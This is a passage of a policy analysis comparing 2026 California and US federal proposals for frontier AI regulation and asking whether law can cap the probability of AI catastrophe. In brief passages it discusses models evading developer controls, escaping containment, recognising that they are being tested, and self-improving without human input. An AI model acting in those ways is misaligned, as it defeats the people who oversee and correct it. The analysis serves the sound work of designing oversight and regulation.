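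Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the last step. They say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also co-led the California report that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach, and now works at Anthropic. He therefore has useful experience of the policy but also an interest in its reputation. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there is time to learn from the act before setting minimum standards.

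California's government has moved toward ARI's position. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

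The resulting recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than companies should set baseline standards, and independent testing should be mandatory during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

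Under these measures, the state would set a minimum threshold instead of leaving the threshold to each company. A company could still set stricter limits, but it could no longer lower them below the state's minimum by revising a document. The recommendations are not law, and legislators would have to decide how to define the minimum and measure progress toward the cap. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

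## What would the proposed US federal laws make binding?

The main federal proposals differ in who must prove what before the government can stop a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep a new advanced model off the market until a regulator approved it. The FRONTIER Act would let companies release models without approval, but the Commerce Secretary could halt one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require models to meet government safety standards. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to persuade a court before blocking anything. None of the four had become law by early December 2026, and none appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

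### What the executive branch already does

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). His later Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is also voluntary. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes it as a "morally binding" agreement that relies largely on companies policing themselves.

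In practice the government seems to go further. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

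If these accounts are right, an officially voluntary review now works much like a license. But without published criteria, a developer cannot know in advance what officials will object to, and outsiders cannot tell whether competing companies get the same treatment.

A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits. A statute would give these demands a firmer legal basis and could restrain officials by requiring them to meet a stated test before they stop a model.

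### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the Democrat Lori Trahan was among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Trahan had backed an earlier draft partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

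The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It would add a yearly independent audit and minimum requirements for the frameworks, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write. Each day of a violation could bring a separate penalty of up to $1 million.

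The largest developers would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. This duty would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both the probability and the size of the benefits and harms count.

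The bill gives no formula, but the simplest reading is that a model's expected benefits must exceed its expected harm. If the expected benefits are worth *B* and a catastrophe with probability *p* would do harm *H*, the risk is acceptable when *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/*H*. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass at any probability below 2%, and one with $100 billion would pass at any probability below 10%.

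The British approach is stricter, because HSE's upper limits normally apply whatever the benefits, and the ALARP duty requires cheap precautions even when risks are below those limits. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a developer whose model was valuable enough could skip a cheap safeguard and still reach an acceptable level of risk. The definition also doesn't take into account whether the people who bear the risk receive the benefits.

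The bill does little to force a developer to reach even this level. A verifier must report at least every six months and recommend corrections for any weakness it finds. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is adequate. A developer that refused to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required reports would face penalties. The list of penalized violations does not include missing an acceptable level or rejecting the verifier's corrections, although the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

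The standard is firmer for the verifier, which would lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it showed that it had caught the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. For the developer, an acceptable level is closer to an advisory threshold backed by public disclosure, since the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment.

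*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers by arguing that nobody yet has tests good enough to call a system safe, and that licensing would create a market for developing them. But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks for the Under Secretary to approve, so two verifiers could use different tests for the same standard.

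The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. ARI argues that verifiers should have no such protection once public safety depends mainly on their work.

### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that reached the same conclusion would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

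According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

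Much would depend on the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, which is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the severity threshold. Read literally, the risk has to exist now but the catastrophe does not have to be close, so a model that might help someone build a biological weapon next year could qualify today. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

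The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July text "a visibility bill at heart" but one with "a big stick attached". The stick applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an emergency order could not cover a model below that threshold, however dangerous it was. Going by the account that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave on December 4, the threshold would probably exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the bill tells them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower it.

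The July version would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties related to catastrophic risk, a provision aimed at laws such as SB 53.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws but still contains no binding federal safety standards. California could therefore enact the mandatory minimum standards that Newsom's advisers recommended, and companies would have to meet them as well as the federal rules.

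### Approval and government standards

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff called for a law placing independent monitors inside every AI company. His MONITOR Act followed on December 3, a day after the SAFE AI Act's text was released, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models, in which private organizations would do the verification. When the evidence about a model's danger is unclear, the act would block its release until the regulator is satisfied, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the release because nobody has shown the model to be dangerous.

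The difference could change the outcome in many cases, because tests of dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results, as Anthropic's biology tests did. Under a licensing system, ambiguous results count against the developer, much as they do in aircraft certification. The system's strictness still depends on what the regulator requires for approval.

The SAFE AI Act, written by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only bipartisan one of the three current bills (Maloy is a Republican). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

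A company could not satisfy these rules just by following its own policy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stricter protections.

The draft is also the first federal bill to address the pace of AI progress directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and stay within limits on how quickly their models' abilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

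A limit on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities. A binding limit on capabilities would make disputes like the one over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress more consequential. A limit on computing power would avoid some of these disputes but would miss progress from better algorithms.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the president signed the bill would take about 7 × 10^24 by the time the standards applied. Until then, the government could stop a model only by showing an emergency. Regulators need some time to hire evaluators and write standards, but the draft could have had simpler duties,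 such as incident reporting, start sooner.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

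Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

Commerce could not act on that report alone. It would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court in Washington, DC, which would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

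| Proposal | Who produces the evidence | What it must show | Who decides first | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Secretary, sometimes after a verifier's referral | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | The model stays available |
| MONITOR Act | The developer and private verifiers | That the model qualifies for approval | The regulator | The model stays unreleased |
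| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Whether the model meets federal standards | Commerce Department | Depends on how the standards treat uncertainty |
| Anthropic draft | Commerce Department | An imminent risk above the severity threshold | A federal court | The model stays available |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized the bill for letting evaluators certify themselves without a license. Bullock expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

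Critics also objected to what the draft would prevent. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and laws such as SB 53 would no longer apply. Hashim concludes that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

That conclusion is plausible, at least for states. California is already using its nuisance law to seek court-ordered changes at OpenAI. Under Anthropic's draft, a company could argue that federal law barred the state from seeking a suspension on similar grounds. The conclusion is less clear for the federal government, because the administration's current power to hold back models seems to depend partly on companies' cooperation.

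Anthropic said the draft set out proposals it had promoted since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

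A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an administration that can stop releases on unstated grounds could favor one company or punish another. Anthropic has a direct interest in court protection, since critics and supporters alike recognize that the government has targeted it. But a court can guard against arbitrary orders without approving each one in advance. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's proposal both let officials act first and face judicial review soon afterwards.

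### When a severity threshold limits the government

SB 53's severity threshold only determines which risks a developer must address and which incidents it may have to report. Companies do some unnecessary paperwork if the threshold is somewhat too low, and the state receives less information if it is somewhat too high.

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same numbers to limit when the government may act. An error matters more here because the threshold would protect the developer. Officials could not use this power against a model they expected to kill 40 people or cause $900 million in damage.

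The government would also have to predict the size of a disaster that had not happened. Suppose Commerce expects a model to enable a cyberattack, with a 30% chance of $2 billion in damage and a 70% chance of $400 million. The average is $880 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold. A court would refuse the order if it required that the damage probably exceed the threshold, but might grant it if a real risk of exceeding it were enough. Politico's account of the draft mentions no required probability, so judges would have to decide how much risk is enough.

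A strict reading of "imminent" would also make it hardest for the government to intervene before a developer publishes a model's parameters, when intervention would work best. At that point, any attack using the model may still be months away. After release, people can download copies that no court order can recall.

Harm spread over many events can also fall below a severity threshold. The FRONTIER Act's July text counts only harm from a single incident. If criminals used one model for 200 separate attacks that each caused $10 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no attack would come close to the threshold. The June draft had no such condition, according to FPF's analysis of it, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sponsors narrowed the definition within weeks but left both numerical thresholds unchanged.

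A high threshold for emergency action is easier to defend when the government also has ordinary powers to deal with smaller or slower dangers. The SAFE AI Act's standards would provide those powers, but only after 18 months. Anthropic's draft has no comparable provision, so Commerce could not act against a company with a weak safety policy and a worrying series of near misses until it could prove that a disaster was imminent.

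### Standards that cannot weaken and a law that expires

In September 2026, 20 organizations sent a letter asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. ARI (2026), which signed the letter, has since described in more detail how such standards could work. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

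Each developer would still write its own framework, including thresholds based on model behavior or test results. The regulator would set and periodically revise minimum standards for these frameworks. It could add risks for frameworks to cover, but could not remove any of the five in the statute: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

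Under the blueprint's no-weakening clause, standards "never fall below a level already set". This would prevent a developer, or a regulator under pressure from developers, from dropping a safeguard because competitors lack it. ARI accepts that advances in safety may still allow the regulator to relax a particular requirement, provided the public's margin of safety does not shrink.

That proviso needs a way to compare margins over time. Suppose the regulator first requires human staff to review dangerous biology requests, and two in every 1,000 get through. A new automated filter then replaces the staff and lets through only one in 1,000. If newer models give much more useful answers, each request that gets through may do more harm, so the total risk could rise even though fewer get through. The clause would prevent open weakening of the safeguards more reliably than it would prevent this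 kind of increase in risk.

A rule that only tightens can also be too rigid. If the regulator sets an unnecessarily strict standard, it may be unable to loosen it without evidence that the safety margin would stay the same. A cautious regulator might therefore start with weak standards, and companies would have a strong reason to fight the initial standards.

ARI proposes that the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. Before then, government reviews would examine how well each part worked. Congress would have to reconsider the law, whereas it could leave an obsolete threshold in a permanent statute indefinitely.

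But expiry could erode the standards more than any exception. Opponents could end all of them at once by blocking the law's renewal, without having to win a vote to repeal it. Nine years is also a long time to live with a mistake in such a fast-moving field. A safer version would require Congress to vote on revisions but keep the existing standards in force until it passed new ones. Legislators who wanted to end the standards would then have to repeal the law openly.

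Under the blueprint, an emergency order to halt a model would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in effect during an expedited case, up to a fixed limit, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to extend it. ARI hopes officials would seldom need this power, because each developer's framework would already contain conditions for stopping. If the developer and regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the blueprint calls for development or deployment to halt until they resolved the dispute. The developer would therefore bear the cost of any delay, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the public exposed to the risk during a dispute.

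### Does any proposal limit probability?

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting a binding limit on the probability of catastrophe. Its definition of acceptable mitigation would require verifiers to consider that probability, but neither the definition nor the sponsor's summary gives a maximum. A verifier could accept a higher probability for a model with greater expected benefits. According to Politico, Anthropic's draft combines a severity threshold with the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". ARI's blueprint relies on capability thresholds and safety standards.

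Hashim and colleagues mention no probability limit in their comparison of the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. Other senators have proposed different controls. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and John Kennedy has proposed an AI "kill switch". In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Congress had no timetable for voting on either proposal.

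Regulators could still set a federal probability limit without a number in the statute. Under the SAFE AI Act, they might decide that a model meets federal standards only if its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is below a certain figure. The FAA similarly set its limits on the risk from rocket launches through regulations. Whether AI regulators could defend such a limit would depend on the wording of their authority and the quality of the estimates behind the number.

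## Could a law set a maximum probability of AI catastrophe?

A legislature could write a maximum probability of AI catastrophe into law, but with the risk models of 2026, nobody could reliably show that an AI system complied. Prominent researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster range from below 0.01% to 99.99%. The same estimate can pass or fail depending on whether the regulator uses its median or its mean. A limit could still make developers justify the risks they take, though for now it would work better as a reason for a regulator to step in than as an automatic ban.

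### Who has proposed a limit?

Few proposals for AI regulation set numerical limits on risk or harm. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared 17 proposals and judged that only four did, including its own.

The best-known figures come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes him as reasoning that if a one in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In January 2026 he suggested perhaps one in 100 million a year, according to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (Stellar Moments, 2026), a summary of an online question session.

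Russell wants a system to be approved for deployment only if its developer shows that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold, as Koch explains in The New World. Russell also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", so a system that might impersonate people could face a looser limit than one that might kill everyone.

Russell's nuclear benchmark is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's working figure for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If Russell had started from the NRC's figure and kept extinction 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The severity of extinction may justify a stricter limit, but the comparison with nuclear power does not.

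The physicist Max Tegmark wants developers to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent system. He named it after Arthur Compton, who put the chance that the first nuclear test would set off a runaway reaction at about one in three million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He proposes no maximum but, according to PC Gamer, expects a standard calculation by several companies to create political pressure for safety measures.

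Other researchers have proposed that regulators set the limits and developers prove that they meet them. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests maximum probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures are only illustrative and have no time period. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a compute threshold unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety, and it recommends nuclear-style risk assessment with a fixed maximum risk.

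*Taking control* also shows that a limit is easy to misread. It describes the NRC's cancer objective as a 0.1% chance that a reactor will increase cancer risks nearby, but the objective limits the added risk to 0.1% of the existing cancer risk.

### A pass-or-fail test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which a system must meet it. A statistical test then estimates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is within the limit. This separates the value judgment about how much risk to accept from the engineering question of whether a system complies.

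The test makes small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often a wrong answer would score higher than the correct one. A broader version repeats this for many inputs and adds a margin of error. The method requires no access to the system's internal workings. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on an automatic braking system.

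The method suits failures that occur at random within known conditions, though the scores don't always follow a normal distribution. It does not cover deliberate attacks. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would search for the rare request that gets past the safeguards, so a random sample of requests would give a misleadingly low failure rate.

Checking compliance with a very low limit also requires a great many tests. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl's method uses to calculate its margin of error, estimating an average failure rate to within 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 184 million samples. Collecting that many may be possible for images of a road, but not for realistic attempts to cause a catastrophe.

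| Proposal | Maximum | What it measures | Intended legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Human extinction, per year in his 2026 remarks | Condition of approval before deployment |
| Max Tegmark | None | Loss of control over a superintelligent system | Developers calculate the figure, which adds to political pressure |
| Wasil and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 for the gravest risks | Each type of risk from a developer's activities, with no period | A regulator's limit that the developer must show it meets |
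| Levy and Perl | Left to a public authority | Internal failures over a defined range of inputs | Pass-or-fail certificate before deployment |

### Choosing a unit and a level

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) distinguishes yearly risks from the risk of a single event, such as the creation of a new kind of AI. Confusing them can change a result a hundredfold. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That is correct if a 10% chance of extinction is spread over a century, at about 0.1% a year. If the 10% applies to a single year, the systems are 10 million to 100 million times too dangerous.

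Published estimates of the risk itself also differ. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is roughly 1% a year, or 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus attribute about 3 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI. Spread evenly, that is about 4 in 10,000 a year. The same paper lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01% in total, which would be within the limit.

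At the other extreme, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. All these estimates concern AI as a whole, but a law that licensed individual models would need an estimate for each model, which is harder to produce.

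Even perfect estimates would not settle how much risk to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes a risk threshold from risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand. It argues that AI safety frameworks have not adequately addressed risk tolerance.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at risks people already accept, by copying another industry or, less often, by comparing costs and benefits. Copying gives little guidance for large disasters, because acceptable levels for accidents killing 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the cost-benefit approach to examine what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. But the benefits of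 growth may go to different people from those who bear the risk, and extinction would prevent future generations, who have no say, from existing.

### Should a risk limit decide individual cases?

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that risk limits should mainly help developers and regulators set capability thresholds. Suppose the limit for biological attacks is 1 in 10,000 a year, and analysts expect two capable groups to attempt one each year. The limit would then allow a model to raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 20,000. Experts would estimate the test score at which a model gives that much help, and that score would become the capability threshold.

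Starting with risk allows comparisons between dangers. Without a common unit, a company could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly cyberattack but insist on 1 in 100,000 for an equally deadly biological attack, and not notice the inconsistency. A risk limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a law that prescribes particular safeguards might lock in bad ones.

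Risk estimates are still unreliable partly because the information they require is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers. A company working alone would have to guess at the threat from attackers, which is one of the most important inputs.

Koessler and colleagues suggest several ways for an estimate to inform a decision without determining it. If the estimate is above the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, run more tests, or wait for the regulator's permission.

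In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them". Most of the company thresholds they examined describe abilities in words. Magic, an AI start-up, includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, but that measures how much a model helps an attacker, not the probability of harm.

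Levy and Perl go furthest, proposing that a system pass or fail according to a numerical threshold. Their proposal is compatible with Koessler and colleagues' caution because it covers a narrower kind of failure that developers can test for repeatedly. That caution still applies to catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues reported in 2026 that frontier AI risk management lacked a stable scientific consensus.

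### What a clean record proves

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale these limits address, but that record cannot show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year. If a model had exactly that risk, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* independent model-years would be

(1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

To be 95% confident that a model's annual risk of causing a catastrophe was below one in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 1,500 years with 20 models in use. Russell's figure of one in 100 million a year would require about 300 million model-years.

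Running a million copies of one model for a year does not provide a million independent model-years of evidence, because the copies share the same flaws and an attacker who finds one can exploit it in all of them. Developers also replace their models every few months, and years of safe operation by weaker models are poor evidence about a stronger one.

Smaller failures can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model escapes its developer's control and then causes mass deaths. If the model had a 1 in 100 chance of escaping each year, and each escape had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year. About 300 model-years without an escape would support the first estimate. Supporting the second would take about 300 harmless escapes, which would be too dangerous to seek out, so that estimate would have to rely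 on simulations and expert judgment.

### Twenty models under one limit

A limit on each model does not limit the total. If 20 models each carried the maximum yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9999^20 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2% a year.

Over ten years, the total risk would be about 2%. It would be lower if the same events tended to make several models fail. If all 20 could fail only at the same moment, it would stay at 1 in 10,000 a year. But a regulator would need evidence to safely assume much overlap.

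Each of the 20 independent models would need a limit of about 1 in 200,000 to keep the total at 1 in 10,000. The regulator would have to decide what happens when a developer introduces a twenty-first model. Tightening every model's limit could suddenly make an approved model illegal, while refusing the new one could keep out a safer product. An overall limit therefore needs a rule for dividing up the allowed risk, perhaps with some reserved for new developers. Launch regulators avoid this problem by setting a limit for each launch, but they don't cap the yearly total.

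Risks also add up across types of harm. Wasil and colleagues list eight illustrative limits, which add up to about 1 in 450 if the events are separate. Most of that comes from two less severe categories, economic shocks and concentration of power. A law that divided catastrophe into many categories would need a stricter limit for each, because adding categories could otherwise raise the total risk it allowed.

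### Median or mean?

An honest risk estimate is a range. Suppose analysts think a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 100,000, with a 5% chance that it exceeds 1 in 1,000. They describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten. The spread of that distribution is

σ = ln(0.001/0.00001)/1.645 ≈ 2.8,

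and its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2):

0.00001 × e^3.92 ≈ 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

The model is well within a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the law uses the median risk estimate, but exceeds it fivefold if the law uses the mean. The law could instead require a stated level of confidence that the risk is below the limit. The analysts are about 79% sure that it is, so the model would pass if the law required 75% confidence and fail if it required 95%.

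The mean is the best measure of risk to use for a limit on the chance of catastrophe. If a model has a 95% probability of being harmless and a 5% probability of carrying a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the median risk is zero. The mean risk is 5 in 10,000, which is the chance of catastrophe the public faces that year.

The drawback is that the mean depends heavily on the least certain part of the estimate. In the lognormal example, almost nine-tenths of the mean comes from the worst 5% of possibilities. Two teams could agree about the most likely level of risk and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about unlikely scenarios.

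Combining experts' estimates raises a similar problem. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 0.01% and another at 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer because it gives less weight to the highest estimate, is about 0.3%. If a law required regulators to consult experts but didn't specify how to combine their estimates, the regulators could choose either result.

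### How good are AI risk models in 2026?

Researchers have methods for modeling AI risk but don't agree on which to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., September 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. This is a problem for the EU's code of practice, which calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining them.

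One leading approach starts with specific scenarios, such as a criminal group using a model to attack a company. Analysts estimate how often such attacks happen without AI, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Experts then use a model's test scores to judge how much the model would change each estimate. A computer combines thousands of random draws from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly harm. Researchers have used this method for several kinds of cyberattack, sometimes replacing human experts with language models.

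Another approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram showing how the probability of one event depends on others. It can include defenders as well as attackers, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. But a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving in response to attacks. It can also become very large, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

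Simpler models avoid this by assuming that events are independent, usually without good reason. Suppose an attack has three stages, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success. If the stages are independent, the whole attack has a 1 in a million chance. But if a group skilled enough to complete the first stage has a 50% chance at each of the other two, the attack has a 1 in 400 chance, which is 2,500 times higher even though the first stage is just as hard.

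The inputs have weaknesses too:

- Test scores can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Models may also recognize that they are in a test.
- Incident reports are incomplete and often omit whether the attacker used AI.
- Experts are expensive to consult properly and need data to calibrate their judgments.
- As AI becomes a routine tool, it gets harder to observe how often attackers would succeed without it.

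Jackson and colleagues see value in building risk models even before the final numbers are reliable, because building them exposes assumptions and shows which step in an attack a safeguard could best block. Some researchers also report risk in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. A band could help a regulator decide which AI model to examine next, but it would be a poor basis for allowing a model at 0.9 in 10,000 and banning one at 1.1 in 10,000.

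### The case for a limit anyway

Russell rejects developers' argument that they cannot comply with a risk requirement because they do not know how. He says it "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations" or for medicines, buildings and airplanes. In the question session that Stellar Moments summarizes, he compared the AI industry to one that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and refuses to offer guarantees because nobody understands the birds.

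This is a strong argument about who should bear the burden of proof. As under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, uncertainty would count against release. But the strictness of the limit then matters less than it seems, because no current method could establish a risk as low as one in 100 million a year for a frontier model. Russell's limit would therefore ban such models until developers found a very different way to build or verify them. Russell accepts that training huge opaque models may be incompatible with the guarantees people need. A legislature that agrees should say openly that it is imposing a ban, since voters might otherwise think companies could meet the limit with more testing.

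Like the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose, a limit could also expose assumptions that companies now make in private. A developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states a number. If it had to publish its risk estimate and the reasoning behind it, outsiders could see whether it disagrees with its critics about the number of attackers, the strength of its safeguards or how much harm is tolerable. The estimate alone would not reveal these assumptions.

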